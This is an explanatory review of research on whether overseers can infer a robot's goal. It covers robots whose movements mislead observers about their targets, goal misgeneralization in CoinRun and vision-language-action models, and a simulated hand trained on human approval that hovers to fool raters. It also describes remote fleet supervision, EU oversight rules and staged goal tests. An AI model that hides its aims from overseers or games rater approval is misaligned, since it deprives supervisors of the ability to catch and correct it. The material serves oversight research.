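The online participants only had to name a target. To find out whether people think a misleading movement is deliberate, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a real robot. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player tried to work out which one and take it first. In two practice rounds, the robot reached straight for each bottle once. In the next round, it seemed to reach for one bottle and then took the other.

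Seven of the 12 players thought the robot had misled them intentionally. Of the other five, three explained the movement by the arm's mechanics, one of them saying that it "had to stretch its arm out", and two thought that a programmer had designed the movement by hand. Those two may well have recognised the trick but attributed it to a person, in which case nine players saw that the movement was meant to mislead them.

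With so few players, the true share of people who would attribute the deception to the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The game also made the trick easier to recognise than it would be in a workplace. Players expect an opponent to try to beat them, and the researchers first asked whether the robot had seemed to be going for the other bottle. A warehouse supervisor would get no such hint, and might have seen the arm make many odd movements for mechanical reasons.

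After the misleading round, players rated the robot as a better adversary but trusted it less. One player who thought the trick was deliberate still trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others agreed it had played by the rules but said they now knew it could trick them.

People find open trickery easier to recognise. In Kim, El-Helou and colleagues' *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot arm offered people a toy ice-cream cone and repeatedly pulled it out of reach before handing it over. The 91 participants, who had not been told to expect deception, rated this handover as more deceptive and more enjoyable than a plain one, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe. However, the robot was openly teasing them and had no hidden target for them to discover.

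*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to an overseer's job. They showed 30 people videos of agents doing tasks with some harmless and some dangerous possible goals. Viewers could press "Suspicious", which notified security and unlocked a second button that stopped the agent, or "Safe" if confident that the agent meant no harm. Each person saw 15 videos, including some in which the agent took an efficient path and hid nothing.

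People found the agents that hid their goals more suspicious than the efficient ones. But deceptive and ambiguous behaviour often delayed suspicion, even when the agent came close to a dangerous goal. People stayed suspicious longest of agents that loitered near a dangerous goal with no apparent purpose. This is probably because a loitering agent looks odd from the start, whereas a deceptive one seems to be heading somewhere harmless. An overseer who watches for aimless or erratic movement may therefore miss a robot whose movement looks purposeful.

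### Learning from repetition

In everyday work, an overseer would see the same robot reach many times and could find out where each reach ended. Dragan and colleagues tested whether this experience helps people guess the target. Each of 51 online participants watched six movements by a dot, guessed the target when the dot was halfway, and then saw the rest. The dot's motion suggested the wrong target every time for one group and was always ambiguous for another. For the third group, it suggested the wrong target in some rounds, including the first, and clearly showed the right one in others.

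The misleading approach fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous one fooled only about 40%. By the sixth round, the people whose dot always misled them had begun to discount its motion, and they did reliably better than the group with the ambiguous dot. But the people whose dot misled them only in some rounds kept trusting its motion. They tended to be wrong in those rounds and right in the others, and they made the most mistakes of the three groups over the six rounds.

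The difference makes sense because, with two targets, a robot that always misleads is as informative as one that never does. An observer who knows its habit can choose the target it doesn't seem to be approaching. That rule is right 90% of the time if the robot misleads her nine times in ten, but only 60% of the time if it misleads her six times in ten. Knowing the robot's habit also helps less as the number of targets grows. With five bottles on the table, ruling out the one the robot seems to be approaching leaves four to choose from.

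Six rounds may be too few for people to learn a more complicated pattern, but 20 rounds did not help either in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021). Sixty students watched a simulated robot approach one of two targets and moved a slider towards the one they thought it was heading for. Their score was the slider's average distance from the true target, where 0 means always at the right target and 1 means always at the wrong one. Leaving the slider in the middle or choosing at random would score about 0.5.

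Half of the students saw a robot that picked its type of movement at random each time, and their errors fell after the first few rounds. The other half saw a robot whose software avoided repeating itself. This second group's average error was 0.57 in the first round and 0.50 in the last, so after 20 rounds they did no better than guessing. The researchers left out the start of each movement, when students could only have guessed, and the end, when the answer would have been obvious.

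Yet everyone in this second group said afterwards that the robot's movement was intentional, and their average trust rating was 2.2 out of 7. They weren't asked whether the robot intended to deceive them. In the bottle game, by contrast, nearly half the players saw no intention after one misleading reach. The difference suggests that repetition makes concealment easier to notice, but it didn't make the target easier to name. An overseer with the same experience would have reason to distrust the robot in general but still couldn't tell which of its movements to stop.

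### Do warnings help?

If people eventually learn to distrust a misleading robot, warning them at the outset might help. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) told 69 online participants that an agent might try to hide its destination. Participants then saw the first quarter, half or three-quarters of paths across a map and estimated how likely each of three or five destinations was. Some agents hid their destinations and others took the best route.

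When participants had seen a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. It improved as they saw more, but the agents that hid their destinations still misled them three-quarters of the way along. Hiding the destination worked better with five destinations than with three.

The researchers also ran a goal-recognition algorithm, a program that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Like the observer model used to plan legible motion, it favoured the destinations for which the path so far involved the least detour. The program did not account for deception, but it was more accurate than the warned participants, even when the agent was honest. By three-quarters of the way along the path, it favoured the true destination on average for every type of agent. Liu and colleagues point out that the best route is easier for a program to calculate than for a person to judge by eye.

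The comparison probably understates what a careful overseer could do. Participants earned $4 for 38 judgements and took 11.5 minutes on average, or about 18 seconds per judgement. The program also had the full map and a list of destinations that included the right one. Still, the result is good evidence that people miss some of the information in a path even when nobody is hiding anything.

Participants also appeared suspicious of honest agents. Early in the honest paths, they gave some wrong destination a higher probability on average than the right one, which the program never did. Liu and colleagues presume that the warning led people to expect a trick. But their measure compares the true destination with whichever other destination a person rated highest, so it can suggest deception when people are only guessing. Someone who assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to three destinations at random will,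 on average, rate the true one ten points lower than the highest-rated wrong one. The experiment also had no unwarned group, so it cannot show what effect the warning had.

In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) recruited 320 people to watch a team of simulated agents spread out across a map and guess which locations the team would end up at. Some participants knew beforehand that the study was about deception, and the others found out only afterwards. In each group, some people saw a team whose movement suggested the wrong locations, some saw a team whose movement was ambiguous, and the rest saw teams that hid nothing. Participants scored points for confident, correct guesses.

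Both forms of concealment lowered scores, and suggesting the wrong locations lowered them more. The warning made no consistent difference, whether or not the team was hiding its destinations. This is some evidence against the idea that a warning makes people suspicious of honest agents. But each condition had only about 40 people, and the scoring method could have hidden an effect. For example, if the warning made people more accurate but less confident, the two changes might have cancelled out.

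Unsurprisingly, a general warning does little, because it gives people no way to tell honest movements from misleading ones. Suppose an arm's movement would make an overseer 90% sure that it was heading for the left-hand bottle if she knew the robot was honest. If there is a 10% chance that the robot is pretending, and a pretence points just as strongly to the wrong bottle, she should be 82% sure. If the chance of pretence is 30%, she should be 66% sure. The warning makes her less confident both when the robot is honest and when it is pretending. The people who did learn to see through a misleading dot had found out that it misled them every time, which is more specific than a general warning.

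Chen and colleagues also found that people did better on honest paths when the destinations were close to the start. The result was similar when the map was flipped left to right, so the side of the screen didn't explain it. People seem to expect an agent to go somewhere nearby. A robot that passes one bottle on its way to another further back might therefore mislead an overseer even if nobody designed it to.

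### What concealment costs

Hiding a target usually makes a robot's path longer. If an arm starts 60 cm from each of two bottles that are 40 cm apart, and goes all the way to one before turning to the other, it travels 100 cm instead of 60. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the most misleading agents tended to take the longest paths, some more than four times as long as the route without deception. Agents that kept several destinations plausible misled the program less but added less distance to their paths.

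Lack of time can therefore prevent concealment. Savas and colleagues calculated misleading routes through Manhattan using real data on traffic speeds. When a simulated vehicle needed at least an 80% chance of arriving within 40 minutes, it first headed towards a false destination. When it had only 30 minutes, it took the shortest route because it had no time for the detour. Similarly, a robot on a production line that has just enough time for each part has little time for misleading movements, unless it is allowed to be late.

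Unexplained detours and delays could warn an overseer that a robot is hiding its target, but honest robots make them too. A robot may take a detour to avoid a person it has detected, and a legible robot exaggerates its movement to help observers infer its goal. A robot can also hide its target without taking a longer route. Masters and Sardina point out in *Deceptive Path-Planning* that one path can be the best route to several destinations. For example, if the shortest routes to a storeroom and a laboratory share a corridor, a delivery robot can hide which one it is going to while it is in that corridor.

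A detour misleads an observer only if she expects the robot to move fairly efficiently. Savas and colleagues show that if she expects it to wander at random, no movement can mislead her, because every target remains equally likely. But this expectation protects an overseer poorly, because she would also learn nothing from a robot that wasn't hiding its target.

### When the truth comes too late

If an observer can watch a robot all the way to its target, the robot must eventually reveal the target, if only by stopping there. Masters and Sardina define the "last deceptive point" as the last point on the robot's path at which another target seems at least as likely as the true one. They measure concealment by how far the robot still has to go after this point. A robot may fool people for ten minutes by circling the wrong target, but if it then has to cross the whole room, an overseer has plenty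 of time to respond.

There is a limit to how close the robot can get before an ideal observer favours the true target. This observer reasons as in the model used to plan legible motion and thinks all the targets equally likely at the start. With two targets, she is certain to favour the true one once the robot is within a distance r of it, where

r = (d + s − s′) / 2

Here d is the distance between the two targets, s is the distance from the start to the true target, and s′ is the distance from the start to the other target. Each distance is measured along the shortest route. When there are more than two targets, the smallest value of r applies.

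If two bottles are 40 cm apart and equally far from the start, r is 20 cm. An arm moving at 50 cm a second covers that in 0.4 seconds. An overseer who needs one second to recognise a wrong target and stop the arm would be too late unless the bottles were more than a metre apart. A mobile robot is easier to stop in time. If it travels at one metre a second towards one of two doors 30 metres apart, also equally far from the start, the overseer has at least 15 seconds.

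She has less time when the target is the nearer object. If the target bottle is 20 cm closer to the start than the other, r falls to 10 cm and she has 0.2 seconds. If the target is a cup directly between the robot and a bottle, r is zero, because a hand reaching for the bottle would also pass through the cup's position. Even an ideal observer cannot tell that the hand is going to the cup until it stops there.

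These times are also optimistic, because r marks only the point where the true target becomes the most likely one. An overseer who wants to be 90% sure before she acts may have to wait longer, and people are slower than an ideal observer. In Chen and colleagues' study, scores were high for every kind of movement by the last step, but by then the agents had reached or nearly reached their destinations. If something blocks the overseer's view near the target, she may miss the revealing part of the movement.

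Whether a late discovery matters depends on what the robot does at the target. An overseer who realises only at the last moment that an arm is reaching for the wrong bottle may be too late to prevent the grasp but still have time to stop the arm before it pours. If the arm is about to press a switch or touch someone, the contact itself may do harm that stopping the arm afterwards will not undo.

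## Does doing a task well show that a learned robot is pursuing that task?

The robots in the deception experiments hid their targets because researchers had programmed them to. A robot with a learned policy can give an overseer the wrong idea of its goal even when nobody means to hide anything. Training shapes what the robot does in the situations it encounters during training, and several goals may produce the same movements in all of them. The robot can then do its job well for months and pursue a different goal when the situation changes.

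### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple computer game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

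This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training, then competently pursues it in new situations. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and argued that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function.

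Nobody could have found the problem by watching the agent train. In the training levels, reaching the end meant reaching the coin, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same movements. Under Bayes' rule, a recording that is equally likely under both goals does not change an observer's belief about which one the agent has. If she began 95% sure that the agent wanted the coin, she would still be 95% sure after watching 100,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a kind of ambiguity, described by Amin and Singh, that an observer can remove only by changing the agent's environment.

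Even after the coin is moved, a success rate can fail to show what the agent is pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, because the coin often lay on its route. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Levels where the agent misses the coin are more informative than levels where it gets the coin. Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would miss it in 5% of the changed levels, and an agent pursuing the end of the level would miss it in 45%. One miss should lower the observer's confidence that the agent is pursuing the coin from 95% to 68%, and a second should lower it to 19%.

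Moving the coin did not settle whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall or just move right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to move right. Yet the part of its software that estimates future reward gave the highest values just before the wall, so an engineer relying on those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

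Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to head for it. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. But the designers had to know to vary the coin's position.

### Robots that keep doing the old task

A robot's instruction can become as irrelevant to its behaviour as the coin was. If tomato sauce is the only thing a vision-language-action model (VLA) has picked up from a certain table, the goals "fetch what the person names" and "fetch the tomato sauce from this table" lead to the same movements.

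Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where objects start. They tested three models that normally succeed more than 90% of the time. When they moved the objects or changed the task, success rates fell to zero or near zero in most cases. The highest success rate with moved objects was 38%, which the model π0.5 achieved on one group of tasks.

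When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. It grasped at the air when they left the spot empty. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed its movement.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage success rates of four of the models before and after four of the changes.

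| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

Newer models cope with such changes much better. In 2025, the best existing model that Fei and colleagues tested averaged 69.6% success across the seven kinds of change. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 87.8% of the time, and π0.5 is only 2.1 points behind. When nothing changes, the *ΔWAM* model succeeds 98.2% of the time.

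But a robot could score this well without following its instructions, because none of the seven changes gives it a different task. Rewording an instruction doesn't affect a robot that ignores it. To test whether a robot uses its instructions, researchers have to remove them or ask for a different task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%, and π0.5's fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. An older model, π0, dropped to 18.5%, so models differ a lot in how much they depend on instructions. All three did badly on the ten tasks that share one scene, where only the instruction identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored about 10% there, roughly the rate expected from picking one of the ten at random. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained and tested without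 instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

The most direct test is to keep the scene the same and name another object within reach. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm went for each object.

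| Model | Setting | Object named in the new instruction | Object from the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Real arm | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real arm | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The real arms also usually completed the wrong task. With π0.5, they picked up the original object in 74% of trials and the object they had been told to pick up in 6%. With GR00T N1.7, the figures were 91% and 3%. An overseer who had not heard the new instruction would have thought the robot was doing its job well.

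The instruction affected how well the arm worked, even though it didn't reliably determine what the arm worked on. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the original object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds that VLAs don't reliably follow instructions about how to do a task either, and suggests that language may serve mainly as a label for the task. An overseer who tells such a robot to pour slowly shouldn't assume that its next movement reflects the request.

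A robot can also carry out a task it was told not to do. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and stalled in the other 25. When they asked for a task without the "not", it succeeded 78% of the time, so the "not" made no detectable difference to how often it did the task. A monitor that measured uncertainty in the model's choice of actions flagged only 21% of the forbidden tasks. The low rate makes sense because such monitors are meant to detect when a robot is about to fail at a task, and OpenVLA was completing the forbidden one.

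OpenVLA dates from 2024, but π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 were still failing to respond to changed targets in October 2026. None of these experiments tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 or the general-purpose language models that now control robots, which may follow instructions better. Most of the tested models had also been fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, often with one task per scene.

### Where the habit comes from

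Narrow training data are a large part of the explanation. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a real arm run by π0 learned one task from one camera's recordings and a second task from another's. When the researchers asked for the second task but showed the model the first camera's view, the arm did the first task, because it had learned to choose its task by the viewpoint.

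Xing and colleagues measure how strongly two such features go together with a score from 0, when the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task, to 1, when it reveals everything. For two equally large batches of recordings with no viewpoint or task in common, the score is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the batches, measured as entropy in bits. If each batch has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the score is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, in every combination, C is 8 and the score falls to a third.

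It falls further if the batches overlap. When the researchers added recordings of a third object, filmed by both cameras, the arm's success with the swapped viewpoints rose from 20% to 75%. But more variety can also make things worse. When they gave each of ten simulated tasks a different viewpoint, one model's success in new combinations dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified every task. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the variation was independent of the task before she takes reassurance from a large and varied training set.

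### Missing skill or a different goal?

A sceptic could reply that these robots are just not very good yet, rather than pursuing a wrong goal. On this view, an arm that grasps at the air has failed to see that the bottle is gone. OpenVLA may have put the bowl on the stove because it didn't understand "not", which appeared in none of the instructions in its final training. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) supports this view for some failures. It finds that VLAs in unfamiliar settings often show a sensible intention but fumble the movement.

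The objection is convincing for many of the results above. When moving the camera cuts a model's success from 94% to 16%, we have little reason to look for another goal, because goal misgeneralization requires the robot to remain competent. The objection is less convincing when an arm smoothly picks up the wrong object. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, all the objects had appeared in training, and the researchers could still read the newly named target from the internal states of the two VLAs, so the models had not lost that information.

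Fang and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations. They measured how often an arm touched the object it had been told to use and how often it finished the task, before and after they removed the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. Across three models, the arms touched the right object in 39% of trials before the removal and 64% after, and the rate of finishing the task rose from 20% to 40%. The arms had therefore been able to do some of the tasks they had failed. But most attempts still failed, and with fewer objects on the table, an arm would touch the right one more often by luck.

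Success after retraining is harder to interpret. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) raised π0.5's success on changed instructions from 0% to 90% by training it on a single new task, but only to 28% by training it on many. Learning one task may just replace one habit with another, so the lower figure is probably the better measure of how well the model learned to follow instructions.

A third possibility is that the robot has no goal in any useful sense and repeats a memorised movement. Langosco and colleagues tested for this in a simple maze by comparing how probable a path was for an agent pursuing some goal fairly efficiently and for a device following a fixed rule. They calculated a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed for an agent that kept going to the place where its goal used to be, but only 7% for one that had memorised a route and moved at random after leaving it. The calculation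 is rarely practical for a real robot because there are too many possible goals and rules, but the idea behind it is easy to use.

Suppose an arm has learned to fetch a bottle and is then asked for a cup. The tester should first check that it can fetch the cup when the cup is alone on the table. If it can, but takes the bottle whenever both are there, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason. She should then replace the bottle with a box, in case any second object disrupts the arm's reach. Finally, she should put the bottle back in a new position with an obstacle in the way. If the arm goes round the obstacle and takes the bottle, it is pursuing the bottle. If it closes its gripper on the old spot, it is repeating a movement. Jiang and colleagues didn't change the scene, so their results can't rule out repetition.

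The right way to repair a robot depends on whether it is making mistakes about the world or has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of how the world works. Improving that model would help with the first problem, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

### Training a robot to look right

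In the cases so far, the evidence was misleading because of which situations happened to come up in training. When people's approval is the training signal, the training itself can favour misleading evidence. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, that shows a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asks which is closer to the goal. Software finds the reward function that best explains the answers, trains the agent on it, and asks about more clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such answers.

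Training on human approval worked less well with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand hovered in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position, and the people judging the clips approved. Their approval reinforced the hovering, without the hand needing any plan to deceive them. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

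Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training favours when raters see only part of what happens. A rater who can't see everything has to estimate how good a clip is from what it probably shows:

apparent value = sum of P(event | what the rater saw) × value of the event

where the sum covers every event that might have produced the picture. Ordinary training on such ratings, with enough of them, produces the policy with the highest average apparent value, whatever its real value.

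Suppose a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 10 and hovering is worth 0, but they look the same on camera. A rater who sees that picture thinks there is a 90% chance of a real grasp, so its apparent value is 9. If the hand tries to grasp, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly drops the object, for an average apparent value of 5.4. If it hovers, it produces the convincing picture 99% of the time, for an average of about 8.9. Training therefore favours hovering, even though its real value is 0 and trying to grasp has an average real value of 6.

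A more suspicious rater would not help here, because she would still need a view in which grasping and hovering look different. If she thought the picture showed a real grasp only half the time, the averages would fall to 3 for grasping and 5 for hovering, so hovering would still have the higher average.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the truly best one because it makes raters overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a robot might hold every object up to the camera before putting it away, and so take twice as long to finish. Lang and colleagues prove that if training on partial views produces a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the raters, the learned policy must show at least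 one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

Correcting for the rater's limited view helps only sometimes. In four small simulated tests, software given an exact model of what the rater would believe found the best action three times, while ordinary training never did. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings also fit other objectives. Ratings of the hand are ambiguous in the same way. A rating of 9 fits a grasp worth 10 and a hover worth 0, but it also fits a value of 9 for both, or a grasp worth 0 and a hover worth 90.

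Many VLAs learn mainly from demonstrations, so this problem affects them only if people's ratings also shape their training. Where it does arise, it weakens the most natural check. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper on OpenAI's method, notes that when nobody can write down the true reward function, researchers can judge the result only by how well it satisfies the person's preferences. An overseer who watches through the raters' camera will see a hand that seems to grasp the object 99% of the time, and more footage from that camera won't show her that the hand is empty.

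## What can an overseer use besides watching?

If an overseer's camera can't show whether a robot's hand is empty, she needs other evidence. She could set up a test that would settle this, use a program to monitor the robot alongside her, or look at records from inside the robot's software. How much these aids can add depends on what supervisors already do, and some supervisors hardly watch the robot.

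### How people supervise robots now

Companies that run driverless cars have few supervisors relative to the number of cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, though the cars are not all on the road at once. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an agent was on duty.

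These agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car's software sends a request when it needs information, and it can use or reject the agent's advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts in a room where the company limits phone use and irrelevant conversation. A US senator had asked for the company's policies on matters such as the ratio of operators to vehicles, but Aurora gave no ratio.

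*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers of seven companies, including these two. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in. The staff generally only give advice, but Tesla's can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

Waiting for a car to request help works when its software detects its own uncertainty. If the software is confident in the wrong goal, nothing triggers a request, so the overseer may never look at the car. Answering a request also involves judging the scene in front of the car, such as whether a road is closed, rather than inferring the car's goal.

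A remote agent's answer can make things worse. The senator's office describes an incident in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Distance adds a delay. Waymo's pictures typically take 250 milliseconds to reach its agents abroad. If a reply takes as long to return, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres before it arrives, even if the agent responds instantly. With the same half-second delay, a robot arm whose target becomes clear only 0.4 seconds before the grasp, as in the earlier example of two bottles 40 cm apart, could grasp the wrong bottle before a correction arrived.

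Someone who works beside a factory arm or lives with a household robot doesn't have this delay and can often reach a stop button. But she usually has other work and looks at the robot only now and then. Some supervisors of mobile machines will be further away. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires makers of autonomous mobile machinery to let a supervisor receive information about it remotely, according to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment.

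### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Overseers must also be able to override the system and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

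A motionless robot is not always safe. An arm that freezes while pouring boiling water will keep pouring, so its designers have to decide what the stop button should do at each stage of a task.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

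Many robots count as machinery, so Article 14 will apply to them only indirectly. The same regulation removed machinery from the part of the Act whose detailed requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. An official memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists the potential for human oversight among the requirements that the machinery rules must reflect.

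A company could provide a screen, some training and a stop button without showing that anyone would notice a wrong goal in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. For a robot arm, a regulator could start by asking what share of its mistakes overseers stop and how often they interrupt it needlessly.

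### How well do supervisors correct a robot?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a real robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they saw fit. They believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the researchers had planned the robot's movements in advance and paid everyone the full amount.

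Half the participants saw an arm that would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without help, and the other half saw one that would have succeeded in 25%. The arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour in half of its planned mistakes and missed the holes altogether in the other half. Its motion was legible, predictable, or illegible. In the illegible condition, the arm first moved towards holes it was not going to use. Ten people saw each combination of skill and motion.

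The researchers had expected people to trust the better arm too much and miss its mistakes. They reported the opposite.

| | Arm right 25% of the time | Arm right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct movements that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

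Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot of the better arm and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail.

The first row of the table is doubtful, though. The paper's appendix lists 1,411 corrections in the 1,920 attempts by the worse arm, about 120 more than the reported rates allow. If people interrupted only 2% of that arm's correct movements, they must have missed only about 3% of its mistakes, and the difference between the two arms would disappear.

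The results on timing don't depend on those rates. People corrected the better arm about a second earlier when its motion was legible or predictable. The researchers probably overstate how certain this result is, because they treated each correction as independent even though every person made many. With the worse arm, people waited until less than 5% of the path was left. Waiting that long was harmless with a plastic shape, but would leave little margin for error with a knife.

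Legible motion had no reliable effect on how many mistakes people missed or how many correct movements they interrupted. Ten people per combination may be too few to detect an effect. People also stepped in late, when almost any motion would have revealed the arm's destination, so an earlier clue may not have helped them.

Participants had an easier job than many overseers. They knew from the shape's colour where it should go, so they could treat any other destination as a mistake without working out what the arm was optimising. Even the better arm would have failed one time in four, which gave them good reason to keep watching. These results don't show what happens when a robot fails once in a thousand attempts, which is when automation bias seems most likely.

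### Staged tests

Participants in that experiment had to wait for the arm to make a mistake. In a staged test, the tester sets up a situation where rival objectives would lead to different actions and sees which action the robot takes.

The best evidence for changing an agent's situation to test its goals comes from tests of learned policies. Agents that had seemed to pursue a coin ran past it when researchers moved it, and real robot arms kept fetching the old object after researchers named a new one. Ordinary success rates had not revealed either problem. The tester also needs no skill at interpreting motion, because she can look at what is in the gripper. Amin and Singh's theorem about varied environments gives further reason to expect that a few well-chosen tests can rule out many objectives.

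Suppose a household robot has spent a month taking used cups to the dishwasher. The cups have always been on the coffee table, with nothing else beside them, and always empty. At least four objectives fit that record:

- Clear used cups, and take care not to spill anything. This is what the owner wants.
- Clear the coffee table, whatever is on it, and take care not to spill anything.
- Hide clutter from the camera in the nearest place that will do.
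- Clear used cups as fast as possible, whatever spills.

The table shows three tests and what the robot should do in each if it has that objective.

| Test | Clear cups carefully | Clear the table | Hide clutter | Clear cups fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on the coffee table, used cup on the windowsill | Takes the cup | Takes the phone | Takes the phone | Takes the cup |
| Used cup on the coffee table, deep open box beside it | Uses the dishwasher | Uses the dishwasher | Uses the box | Uses the dishwasher |
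| Half-full cup, with a short bumpy route and a long smooth one | Long route | Long route | No clear prediction | Short route |

No single test separates all four objectives, but each objective leads to a different combination of results. The tester should write down her predictions first, so that she can't explain away an unexpected result. She should also check, as in the earlier test with the bottle and the cup, that the robot can take each option. Using a dummy phone and a plastic cup of water will limit the damage if a test goes badly.

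One trial of each test isn't enough, because robots are inconsistent. Even after 30 passes in a row, the tester can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. A failure is more informative than a pass, because if the phone ends up in the dishwasher even once, the tester knows that this can happen and can look for the reason.

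She can also measure a trade-off by varying one of the tests. Suppose she wants to know how much extra time the robot will take to avoid bumps while carrying a half-full cup, and thinks the answer is between 0 and 64 seconds. She first makes the smooth route 32 seconds longer than the bumpy one. If the robot still takes the smooth route, she tries 48 seconds next. If it doesn't, she tries 16. Four such tests narrow the answer to a four-second range if the robot chooses consistently. The owner can then say whether the robot is careful enough.

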